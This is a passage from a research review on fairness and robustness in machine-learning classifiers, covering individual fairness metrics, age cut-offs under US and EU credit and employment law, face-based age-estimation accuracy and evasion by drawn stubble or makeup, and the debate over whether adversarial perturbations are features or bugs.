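The same change can affect similar records differently. In one example, two versions of a 16-year-old's record differed only in race, and the model assigned probabilities of 88% and 89% to the correct answer. The attack changed "Grade 10" to "Grade degree" and replaced the age with a marker for an unknown word. The probabilities fell to 58% and 48%, so only the second decision changed. Li and colleagues often found that similar people's scores moved in the same direction but by different amounts, and one crossed the decision boundary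 first.

However, these edits may not be harmless. "Grade degree" means nothing, and a person's age is highly relevant to whether they have a job. Li and colleagues assume that the correct answer stays the same, so the average of 26.6% is weak evidence of how often a trivial correction to a file would cause an error. The unequal decisions are harder to excuse, because both altered records contained the same information apart from race, and the classifier had no legitimate reason to treat them differently.

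Reporting only one of the two properties also makes manipulation easier. Li and colleagues replaced selected test records with altered ones, which raised an unchanged model's measured accuracy from 84.4% to almost 100% and lowered its fairness score from 95.3% to 83.7%.

### Groups that lie closer to the boundary

Noise can affect groups unequally even when a classifier makes no mistakes on the original data. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this robustness bias. They measure the share of each group that is classified correctly and lies further than a chosen distance from the decision boundary. In their toy example, a classifier is 100% accurate for two groups, but a small perturbation can change the decision for 70% of one group and 30% of the other. With a different boundary, the classifier is just as accurate, and the perturbation can change the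 decision for 30% of each group.

They then examined image classifiers, including several that estimated age groups from faces. In all of these models, images of Black people tended to lie closer to the boundary and images of Asian people tended to lie further away. For other groups, results varied by model. Nanda and colleagues conclude that both the data and the learned boundary contribute to these differences. They stress that estimating age from faces is a flawed task and use it only to demonstrate the effect.

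For deep networks, these results depend on estimates of the distance to the decision boundary. In a simple model where the exact distance is known, estimates from attacks correctly showed whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 of 151 cases. Estimates from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, were correct in 101. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than the result for any single group.

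A boundary can be just even if one group tends to be closer to it than another. If many members of one group earn close to $30,000, typing errors in their files are more likely to change the decisions about them, even when the classifier applies a $30,000 rule correctly. Better records or a second check near the line may then be a better remedy than moving the line, which would change who qualifies. The case for changing the classifier is much stronger when an equally accurate boundary would spread the risk more evenly, as in the toy example.

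### Who sets the distance and the tolerance?

The main objection to individual fairness is that people disagree about who counts as similar. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, report that applied work uses individual fairness less than group fairness for this reason. They also warn that measuring the distance between people using biased features can preserve existing inequality.

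Dwork and colleagues describe how a lender can treat similar people alike and still discriminate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people belong to a minority, and that a distance based on credit scores puts 90 of them in a low-credit cluster with 90 others. A lender who dislikes the minority can show everyone in this cluster a hostile advertisement, which drives away 90% of the minority but only 10% of everyone else. For such cases, Dwork and colleagues suggest requiring equal outcomes for the two groups and relaxing the requirement to treat similar people alike when they belong to different groups. Some people with similar scores may then receive different treatment because of their group.

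The tolerance is also open to dispute. Ding, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, studied models that perform several tasks at once and found that fairness rankings can change if each model's tolerance is based on its own internal distances. Suppose that model A's predictions for similar cases differ by 0.20 and model B's by 0.30. With tolerances of 0.10 for A and 0.28 for B, A exceeds its limit by 0.10 and B by only 0.02, so B looks fairer. With a shared tolerance of 0.15, A exceeds the limit by 0.05 and B by 0.15, so A looks fairer. Ding and colleagues recommend fixing one tolerance in advance for all models, which makes the comparison consistent but does not show that 0.15 is the right limit.

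Dwork and colleagues reply that institutions already use such distances, for example when lenders rely on credit scores or colleges combine grades with test results. They want these distances made public and open to challenge, and expect that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would often supply them. Machine learning could help construct a distance, and expert panels could judge selected pairs of people, especially pairs from different groups.

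Other researchers have tried to learn the distance from human judgements. Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, describe one method that asks which of two people a third person resembles more, and another that does not assume people's answers are consistent with any distance. However, experts may share the prejudice that the distance is meant to exclude, and they can judge only a few pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that sampling cannot guarantee the condition for every pair in the population.

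Yeom and Fredrikson instead propose starting from a finished model and deriving the smallest distance under which it is fair, because judging a distance may be easier than inventing one. For a linear score, the weights in this distance are the sizes of the model's coefficients. If a bank's score changes by 0.02 per $1,000 of income, 0.3 per missed payment and 0.05 with gender, those three numbers are the weights. A critic can object to the 0.05 without first settling the other two. For neural networks, they adapt randomized smoothing so that the output is fair under any chosen distance of this weighted kind. On four datasets, the smoothed networks were often about as accurate as the originals.

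Castiglione and colleagues train a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other features, and test whether changes that alter this prediction also alter the decision. This avoids having to choose a distance, but the test still needs a tolerance, and it treats every effect of the protected attribute on the other features as irrelevant. If gender affects people's incomes, for instance, a bank that considers income may fail the test, although many people would regard income as a legitimate criterion.

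The law can settle part of the dispute. A ban on using race or gender sets the distance between two applicants to 0 if they differ only in that attribute, and a monotonicity rule fixes whether a missed payment can count for or against an applicant. Age is harder because the law protects it in some decisions and permits its use in others. Neither the ban nor the monotonicity rule specifies how much extra income makes up for a missed payment, so the bank must choose that figure unless a regulator does.

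## Age-based decisions: when a small difference in age should change the outcome

Age enters decisions about people in four ways, and the proper effect of a small difference in age is not the same in each.

When the law sets an age threshold, the right decision can change overnight, since someone may be too young to vote on Monday and old enough on Tuesday. Regulation B, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rules on lending discrimination, defines age as the number of fully elapsed years since birth. For a lender, an applicant's age therefore stays constant for a year and then increases by one.

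When age is a gradual predictor, a small difference in age should change an estimate only slightly. Insurers and doctors use age this way because the risk of illness rises gradually over the years. The same applies to a reverse mortgage, a loan that pays money to a homeowner and usually comes due when the owner dies or moves out. According to CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, lenders typically calculate the payments from the home's value, the interest rate and the borrower's life expectancy. A borrower who is one day older should get almost the same payments, and a large jump would suggest a fault.

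In many hiring decisions, age is a protected attribute and should have no effect. An employer choosing between programmers aged 45 and 55 usually has to ignore the age difference.

Software can also estimate age from a photograph of a face. The photograph shows age only roughly, and changing its pixels can move the estimate across an age cutoff even though the person's age hasn't changed.

General fairness tests do not distinguish between these uses of age. Ma and colleagues list age among the sensitive attributes that should not affect a decision, but they also mention an age gap of a few years as the kind of small difference in an ordinary attribute that fairness tests can tolerate. Neither treatment suits a voting age, where a small difference in age should change the outcome.

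### A cut-off at 18 under the four views

Suppose a rule outputs "eligible" from a person's 18th birthday and "not eligible" before it. Fixed-radius robustness counts this change as a fault at any radius. With a radius of 30 days, the rule fails the test for everyone less than 30 days from their 18th birthday.

The verdict can depend on how a file stores age. In a loan example by Zhao and colleagues, age takes whole numbers from 0 to 100. With a tolerance of half a year, no two different ages count as close, so a cut-off at 18 passes. With a tolerance of one year, 17 and 18 count as close, so the same cut-off fails even though it treats people exactly as before.

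The confidence-based version, which exempts low-confidence decisions, does not help. When the date of birth is known, the rule's confidence is 100% on both sides of the age cutoff, so no threshold below 100% exempts it.

Under the true-class view, the rule is correct because the law is the standard and the rule matches it at every age. This view also distinguishes between identical-looking changes to a record. Changing a birth year from 2009 to 2008 is a correction if 2009 was a typing error, but fraud if 2009 was right, because the true class depends on the person's real date of birth and not the recorded one.

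A correct age rule passes under the adaptive view only if the data include people close to the age limit. As with the parcels near 20 kg, such examples may be missing. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) studies an age limit of 13 and needed photographs of people on both sides of it. One of its datasets records ages only in ranges, and the range from 10 to 19 straddles the limit, so the baseline test uses children aged 3 to 9 and adults aged 20 to 29. A 9-year-old in that test is 11 years younger than the nearest eligible person and would get a radius of half that, 5.5 years. A classifier would then have to answer "too young" up to the age of 14.5, so one that correctly applied the limit of 13 would fail.

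The voting-age cut-off violates Dwork and colleagues' fairness condition if the distance between people measures maturity, because one day makes almost no difference to maturity. Their lottery would satisfy the condition, but it would mean drawing lots to decide which 17-year-olds may vote. If the distance also counts legal status, the cut-off satisfies the condition, but only because someone has built the cut-off into the distance.

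The relevance view therefore depends on whether the line is legitimate. A fixed age is easy to check, leaves officials little room for favouritism and excludes nobody permanently, but some 17-year-olds would vote more thoughtfully than some 30-year-olds. These arguments are about the line as a whole, and nobody defends it by claiming that people mature on their 18th birthday.

### An invented credit model with a gap at 44

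Age cutoffs that nobody chose are harder to defend. Suppose a credit model requires a score of 0.50 for approval and gives an applicant 0.62 at age 43, 0.47 at 44 and 0.63 at 45, with income, debts and everything else unchanged. The applicant would be approved at 43, refused at 44 and approved again at 45. A tree ensemble could produce this pattern if a few 44-year-olds in its training data happened to default, since two splits on age, at 43.5 and 44.5, are enough to score 44-year-olds separately.

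A stability test with a tolerance of one year flags the gap, but it flags a cut-off at 18 just as readily. A monotonicity test, which checks that the score moves in only one direction as a feature rises, is more informative:

- If the score may only rise with age, the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 is a violation.
- If the score may only fall with age, the rise from 0.47 to 0.63 is a violation.

The model fails the test in both directions, and the tester can find this out without repayment records. A model with a single cut-off changes its decision only once, so it passes in one of the two directions.

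The true relation between age and repayment may not be monotonic. If middle-aged borrowers are the safest, a sound score rises and then falls with age, and a monotonicity test would wrongly reject it. The tester can instead require the approved ages to form one unbroken range, but the invented model fails that test too. It would pass only if the tester assumed that risk peaks in middle age, and a peak exactly one year wide would still need an explanation.

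A second invented model gives applicants 100 points minus their age, so an 18-year-old gets 82 points, a 61-year-old 39 and a 62-year-old 38. The score drops by exactly one point at every birthday, and the model passes a monotonicity test that requires the score to fall with age, but it would still be unlawful in the United States.

### Age in US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, bans age discrimination against any applicant who is legally able to sign a contract. Scoring systems derived from data may still consider age if they are "demonstrably and statistically sound", but they may not assign an elderly applicant's age "a negative factor or value".

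CFPB requires any system that awards points for age to give applicants aged 62 or older at least as many points as the most favoured group of younger applicants. In the second invented model, 18-year-olds are the most favoured group, with 82 points, so giving a 62-year-old 38 points breaks the rule. Holding the score constant from 62 onwards would not be enough. The lender could keep the decline up to 61 only by raising the score from 39 to at least 82 on the 62nd birthday. That version would meet the requirement but fail the monotonicity test in both directions, while the original, unlawful model passes it. Leaving age out or letting the points rise with it would be a more natural remedy.

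The gap at 44 is a different legal problem, since the special protection begins at 62. The lender would have to show that the scoring system was statistically sound, which would be hard if a handful of defaults had caused the gap. The refused applicant is also entitled to specific reasons, so the lender could not just cite a low score.

Loan officers who judge each application individually have less freedom to use age than a scoring system does. They cannot refuse an applicant for being 60, but they can consider age when it affects another relevant factor. For example, an elderly applicant might not qualify for a 30-year mortgage with a 5% deposit, because the loan could outlast the borrower and selling the home might not cover the debt. The officer can explain this reason to the applicant, who might then qualify with a larger deposit or a shorter loan.

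A lender may also use one scorecard for applicants under 30 and another for everyone else. The CFPB does not regard this as scoring age, provided that the card used for elderly applicants also covers a wide range of younger ones. When applicants turn 30, they move to a card that may weigh their income or debts differently, so the decision can change overnight even though neither card awards points for age.

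A criterion that never mentions age can still favour one age group. For instance, a lender who scores the length of an applicant's credit history disadvantages young people. Regulation B used to include an "effects test", under which such a criterion could be unlawful because of its results if it had no legitimate business justification. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) explains that the CFPB removed this test in a rule published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. A neutral criterion now counts as discrimination only if somebody designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group.

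The change may not last. The National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued over it on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Rouzer writes for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this suit as the second. The requirement for applicants aged 62 or older remains in the current regulation.

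### Age in employment law

The main US statute on age in hiring, the *Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967*, prohibits employers from refusing to hire people, dismissing them or paying them less because of their age. Congress objected to "arbitrary age limits regardless of potential for job performance" and wanted employers to judge older people by ability. That aim is close to Dwork and colleagues' principle that only differences relevant to the task should count.

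As exceptions, employers may use age where it is a genuine qualification that the business reasonably needs, and they may rely on reasonable factors other than age. They may not comply by cutting anyone's wages, even though a purely comparative definition of fairness would allow it.

The Act restricts arbitrary age limits, but it has an age limit of its own. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 631. Age limits*, its prohibitions cover only people who are at least 40, so workers gain protection on their 40th birthday. A hiring program that rejects applicants for being 39 does not violate this Act, but one that rejects them for being 40 does unless an exception applies.

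EU law has no such minimum age. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000), which is still in force, bans age discrimination in employment at any age, so a 25-year-old rejected as too young can also complain. Unlike the revised US lending rule, it also bans neutral criteria that disadvantage people of a particular age, unless the employer can justify them.

Article 6 of the directive lets member states permit different treatment based on age. A legitimate aim must objectively and reasonably justify the difference, and the means of achieving that aim must be appropriate and necessary. Examples include minimum ages for access to jobs, and maximum recruitment ages based on the training a post requires or the need for a reasonable period of work before retirement. Article 6 also allows occupational pension schemes to use age in actuarial calculations, as long as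 this does not lead to sex discrimination. Eurofound, an EU agency for research on working life, describes the possible exceptions as extensive.

Suppose a railway needs two years to train a driver and accepts no recruits over 55. Someone one day too old would probably drive as well as someone one day younger, but Article 6 does not require the railway to show a difference between them. The railway has to show that recovering the cost of training is a legitimate aim, that the age limit serves this aim and that a milder measure would not. A limit of 35 would be much harder to justify, but a test that only compares similar people cannot distinguish it from a limit of 55, because both limits separate people whose ages differ by one day.

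### How accurately software can estimate age from a face

The examples so far assume that the decision-maker knows the person's age. Many websites and shops do not, and some estimate it from a photograph. Photographs of someone taken the day before and the day after their 18th birthday look the same, although the right decision differs. A classifier that sees only the face therefore cannot apply the age limit exactly, and for some people close to 18 it will be excessively invariant, oversensitive or both.

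The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests age-estimation programs. In 2014, the most accurate one had a mean error of 4.3 years and came within five years of the true age for 67% of the images. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* reports a mean error of about 2.76 years for the best program in a later evaluation, which used photographs submitted with applications. This figure averages results for both sexes and 13 ages. The two tests used different photographs, so their results are only roughly comparable.

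Errors are smaller for children but still large compared with the age ranges websites want to separate. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* describes the October 2024 results, in which the best program for ages 13 to 16 had a mean error of 1.88 years. Its true positive rate for this group was only 57%, and its false positive rate for children aged 8 to 12 was 8.3%.

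One remedy is a buffer above the legal age. Under the Challenge 25 policy, customers who look under 25 must show identity documents, although the legal age is 18. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a report that NIST continually updates, measures how often programs estimate people aged 14 to 17 to be over 25. It also tests thresholds of 28 and 31. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, the lowest false positive rate for Challenge 25 in the results of 15 May 2026 was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point.

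This buffer disadvantages young adults. To estimate roughly how much, suppose that age estimates are normally distributed around the true age, with a mean absolute error of 2.75 years and therefore a standard deviation of about 3.45 years.

| Estimated age required | 17-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds who must show a document | 30-year-olds who must show a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 39% | 28% | almost none |
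| 21 | 12% | 61% | under 1% |
| 25 | 1% | 93% | 7% |

Without a buffer, the program lets in more than a third of 17-year-olds. With a threshold of 25, it stops nearly all of them, but it also stops nearly all 20-year-olds, who are entitled to enter. These figures are illustrative, since real errors vary with age, sex, ethnicity and picture quality. Hanaoka and colleagues report measures of both "ineffectiveness" and "inconvenience" because a higher threshold stops more minors but also more adults who are allowed in.

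If the website refuses everyone below the threshold, it wrongly refuses these young adults. If it asks for a document instead, it is doing something more like abstaining, which Laidlaw and Feizi recommended for inputs near a decision boundary. This request is harmless only for people who have a suitable document and are willing to show it.

### Drawn stubble and lipstick

The NIST figures describe people who are not trying to look older, but some children do try. Biometric Update's *Basic visual manipulations can fool some FAE, but there's a solution* cites a survey by the charity Internet Matters, in which 32% of UK children had got around an age check, for example by entering a false birthday or drawing on facial hair.

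Sarridis and colleagues tested how well such changes work on photographs of children from three datasets. A program drew stubble, a moustache, eye makeup or lipstick in the right place on each face. Seven models then estimated each child's age from the original and altered pictures, and any estimate of 13 or more counted as a pass. Three of the models were built to analyse faces, two were image-and-text models adapted to predict age groups, and two were general chatbots that accept images.

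The flip rate is the share of children whom a model correctly judged to be under 13 before the change but not after it. As a further test, the researchers used an image generator to make photorealistic versions of the same changes.

| Change | Average flip rate, drawn | Highest flip rate, drawn | Average shift in estimated age, drawn | Average flip rate, photorealistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubble | 20.8% | 61.4% | +2.9 years | 36.3% |
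| Lipstick | 9.9% | 39.5% | +1.6 years | 8.8% |
| Eye makeup | 4.8% | 22.4% | −0.2 years | 9.8% |
| Moustache | 2.5% | 8.4% | +0.1 years | 15.7% |

The models differed widely, which the averages do not show. MiVOLO, a model built to estimate age and sex, had the highest flip rate for stubble on all three datasets. LLaVA-1.6, one of the chatbots, had a flip rate of no more than 7.3% for any drawn change. A drawn moustache even slightly lowered MiVOLO's age estimates on two of the datasets.

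An overall accuracy score is a poor test of robustness because it can hide changes in individual decisions. Eye makeup lowered the average age estimate slightly, and the share of children whom the models correctly judged to be under 13 fell by only 1.1 percentage points. But 4.8% of the correct decisions flipped. The makeup also corrected some wrong decisions, which offset most of those losses.

The changes affected some groups of children more than others. On one dataset, stubble flipped about 24% of correct decisions for Indian and Black children but 14% for East Asian children. Every change flipped decisions more often for girls than for boys, and the relative gap was widest for eye makeup (4.8% for girls and 2.4% for boys).

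A buffer would reduce these failures but might not remove them. Drawn stubble raised MiVOLO's estimates by an average of 6.8 to 8.6 years, depending on the dataset. If it had the same effect on 17-year-olds, whom the study did not test, the increase would be about as large as Challenge 25's seven-year buffer.

Training helped more. Sarridis and colleagues kept each model's internal features fixed and trained a small new classifier on top of them. They added altered pictures equal to 1% of the underage training examples and used a method that gives more weight to cases that contradict a model's shortcuts. MiVOLO's flip rate for stubble fell to 3.7%, about 31 percentage points lower than with ordinary training on the same pictures. So the features already contained enough information for a classifier to resist the change. But the researchers trained and tested on the same four types of drawing,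 so a child with a different disguise might still be classified as an adult.

All the changes in the study were digital, and nobody tested real children wearing real makeup. Websites may combine a face estimate with other signals, such as account activity, which could catch some errors. The flip rates therefore measure the weakness of the face models and may overstate how often a child would get past a complete system.

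By the true-class standard, every one of these flips is a fault, because a drawing does not change a child's age. Unlike the invisible perturbations that fool image classifiers, these changes are visible to anyone and were found without optimisation. A pixel-based perturbation ball small enough to be invisible would exclude them, so a model could be perfectly robust in the fixed-radius sense and still fail this test. Drawn stubble works because it copies a feature that is good evidence of adulthood in ordinary photographs. A model that ignored stubble would probably estimate the age of honest users less accurately.

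## Are adversarial perturbations noise, or do they carry features?

Unlike stubble drawn on a face, the perturbation that turns "panda" into "wombat" has no obvious meaning, and it usually looks like static even when magnified. If the perturbation is only noise, the classifier is malfunctioning when it changes its decision. But if the perturbation contains a pattern that distinguishes wombats from pandas, the classifier is responding to evidence, though perhaps evidence it should ignore.

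### Random noise rarely changes a decision

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, compared computed perturbations with random ones. For each image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that made a network misclassify it. When this attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random perturbations on the same image, with L2 sizes up to 2, 5 or 10 times that of the computed one. They counted an image as vulnerable to noise if any of the 2,000 caused an error.

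| Images | Vulnerable to the attack | Of these, vulnerable to noise up to 2 times as large | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |

The first three rows give medians over two-class networks, and the last row is for a standard 1,000-class network.

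Geometry explains most of the difference, because random shifts mostly cancel, as they do for a linear classifier. If the decision boundary near an image is flat, random noise in *n* dimensions typically moves the image towards or away from it by only 1/√n of the noise's length, or about 1/55 for a CIFAR image. Noise ten times as long as the adversarial perturbation therefore typically moves the image by less than a fifth of its distance to the boundary, and half the time the movement is away from the boundary. Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance of crossing a flat boundary shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Real boundaries are curved, which is probably why very large noise succeeded more often than this calculation predicts.

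A test with random noise can make a vulnerable network look safe. On CIFAR-10, training with noise hardly reduced vulnerability to attacks and considerably lowered accuracy.

So the perturbations have a definite structure relative to the network. But the geometric argument applies to any flat boundary, including one learned from meaningless data. Testing whether a perturbation also corresponds to something in the images requires a different experiment.

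### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers are vulnerable because they use patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can reverse. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

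average of y · f(x) > 0.

A feature is robustly useful if its average correlation with the correct label stays positive when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to every input. A useful but non-robust feature has a positive average correlation on unaltered inputs and a negative one under attack.

The task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature matches the class 95% of the time and has an average of 0.90. An attack that shifts every feature by 0.06 lowers this average only to 0.84, but it lowers the scaled mean of the weak features from about 0.95 to about −0.95.

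To test whether real images have non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They picked a target class for every training image, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog, and computed a small perturbation that made the classifier output the target.
3. They labelled the altered image with the target class, so that a picture that still looked like a dog now had the label "cat".
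4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images and labels only.
5. They tested the new classifier on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

One version used random targets, and another assigned them by a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, had the target "cat".

| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
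|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, targets by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Every training label looked wrong or at best arbitrary to a person, yet the new classifier recognised ordinary dogs as dogs. It could have learned this only from the perturbations. If the perturbations had exploited quirks of the first classifier, the new one would have learned patterns that are irrelevant in ordinary images, and its accuracy would have been close to chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10.

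The result for the fixed rule is more striking, although the accuracy is lower. Under this rule, the visible shapes also predict the training labels, because every image labelled "cat" looks like a dog. A classifier that relied on the shapes would classify ordinary dogs as cats and get almost every test image wrong. The new classifier's 43.7% accuracy means that it often relied on the faint pattern, even though the shapes also predicted the training labels.

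*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and reproduced the effect, obtaining 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with a fixed rule.

The features view also explains why a perturbation computed for one network often fools others. Networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns, so an attack on a shared pattern works on all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original perturbations.

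They then ran the reverse experiment, building training images that mainly contained the features used by a robust network. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with some robustness. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, such a classifier got 42.2% of images right under attack at an L-infinity radius of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the original images. But at 8/255 its accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network trained on adversarial examples, so changing the training images did not replace adversarial training.

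### Leaked shapes and copied classifiers

One objection is that the perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces can explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy when the targets are random.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept this and explain how it happens. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the images labelled "cat" are half cats and half dogs, so the feature initially averages 0 among them. The attack raises that average to 0.1 and lowers the average among images labelled "dog" to −0.1. A new classifier can learn the correct rule from this small difference.

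Leakage cannot explain the result for the fixed rule, under which every image labelled "cat" shows a dog. The attack raises the feature only from −1 to −0.9, so the feature still points to the wrong answer, and a classifier that used it would do worse on ordinary images.

Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new classifier was in effect copying the old one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one is not simply reconstructing the old one's weights. It may be copying the old network's features, but that would help on ordinary images only if those features were useful for classifying them, as Engstrom and colleagues claim.

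*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues measured usefulness with only one kind of learning, training classifiers on labelled images. It proposes that a truly useful feature should remain useful across different learning methods. This is a reasonable requirement if "real" means a property of cats in general, but a pattern can fail to meet it and still help a classifier predict labels on ordinary test images.

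### The same effect in medical images

A similar experiment has since worked on medical images. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) used five collections of small images from different kinds of medical imaging. They perturbed the images towards random classes by at most 4/255 per pixel, relabelled them and trained new networks on them.

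All five networks did much better than chance on unaltered test images. Accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 59.24% on PathMNIST (tissue samples), where guessing gets 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), where guessing gets 50%. The effect therefore also occurs outside photographs of animals and vehicles. However, Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so leaked visible features may account for part of this accuracy. They also tested only one type of network, on images of 32 by 32 pixels.

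### Patterns that people can recognise

Some perturbations contain patterns that people can recognise once much of the noise is removed. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) suspected that each network's perturbation contains part of a meaningful pattern, obscured by noise. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, they generated perturbations on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network. Averaging the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph cancelled much of the noise.

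The averaged perturbations often showed the outline of the object in the photograph, such as a shark or a frog. People who saw only the magnified average perturbation named the right class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A network that had not contributed to the averages classified 56.0% of them correctly, but only 5.5% of perturbations from a single network, about the same as guessing.

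These attacks aimed for any wrong answer, and the outlines were mostly negatives of the original object. Adding a negative lowers the contrast of the features that identify the object, which Menn and colleagues call masking. Attacks that aimed for a particular class sometimes had a subtler effect, adding features of that class instead. A perturbation from "hen" to "cock" made the comb larger and redder, and one from "Siamese cat" to "tiger" added orange fur and stronger stripes. Menn and colleagues chose closely related classes to show this effect because there are many different ways to turn a car into a snake, and they cancel out in the average.

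The recognisable part of the perturbation, which lies on the object, also causes much of the loss in accuracy. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the original photographs correctly. Perturbing only the object, by 0.02 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, lowered this to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. Perturbing only the background lowered it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%, although the background covered a larger area.

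Averaging across 270 networks keeps what they have in common and removes what is specific to each. The study is therefore good evidence that perturbations share a meaningful component, but it does not establish that this component makes each attack succeed.

### Perturbations that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, shows that a perturbation can fool a network without carrying anything useful. A standard attack that turns a dog into a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid such hints, he trained ten additional networks and searched for perturbations that fooled the target network while these ten kept giving the correct answer. In formula form, the attack minimises

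error of the target network on the class "plane" + average error of the ten others on the class "dog".

He then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, with each class moved to the next one by a fixed rule. At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the results were:

| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Also fools a newly trained network, with the same wrong class | 52.1% | 0.8% |
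| New network trained on the perturbed images: accuracy with the correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Same network: agreement with the shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

His attack was almost as successful against its target, but a new network learned nothing useful from the perturbations. It learned to match the visible shapes with their wrong labels, so it labeled most dogs as the next class. Even with the standard attack, the new network followed the shapes more often than the perturbations at this setting. With L2 perturbations, it followed the perturbations more often, predicting the correct labels 33.2% of the time and the shifted ones 27.3%.

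Nakkiran also constructed a task in which the data have no fragile features. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. But a network that trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its prediction on almost every test image after a shift of 0.01 per pixel. The same network was robust early in training, before it had memorised those labels, so its vulnerability came from overfitting.

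Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that adversarial examples can have other causes. Their group replies that fixing such bugs will not remove the vulnerability as long as useful non-robust features exist. They also point out that Nakkiran's perturbations hardly transfer between models, as expected if other perturbations transfer because models share features.

Another criticism, from Nakkiran, is that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust twin that agrees with it on all the data. For instance, if the first number in each input is a robust feature and the second is always zero, the first plus nine times the second is such a twin. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) similarly constructs a feature by combining a useful robust part with a useless fragile one.

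The relabelling experiment rules out this possibility better than the definition does. An attack on such a mixture would alter only the useless part, so a classifier trained on the altered images would learn nothing about ordinary ones. The classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues trained did learn something about ordinary images, so at least some of the fragile patterns must have been useful in themselves.

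### How often each kind occurs

Crawford and colleagues measured how often attacks use shared features and how often they exploit a peculiarity of a single network, which they call an adversarial bug. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and compared the copies' average output before and after the perturbation. The score is

change in the copies' output ÷ typical difference between natural images of the two classes.

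A score of 1 means that the perturbation changes the copies' output as much as replacing a real dog with a real cat would. A score near 0 means that the copies hardly react, so the weakness belongs to the attacked network alone. These are the shares of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.10:

| L-infinity radius | Ordinary network | Network trained on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
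| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

For the ordinary network, the smallest attacks mostly exploited bugs. At 8/255, the usual radius for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, nearly all attacks altered shared features. Exploiting a bug often takes a smaller perturbation than reversing a feature, but attacks tend to alter features when larger perturbations are allowed.

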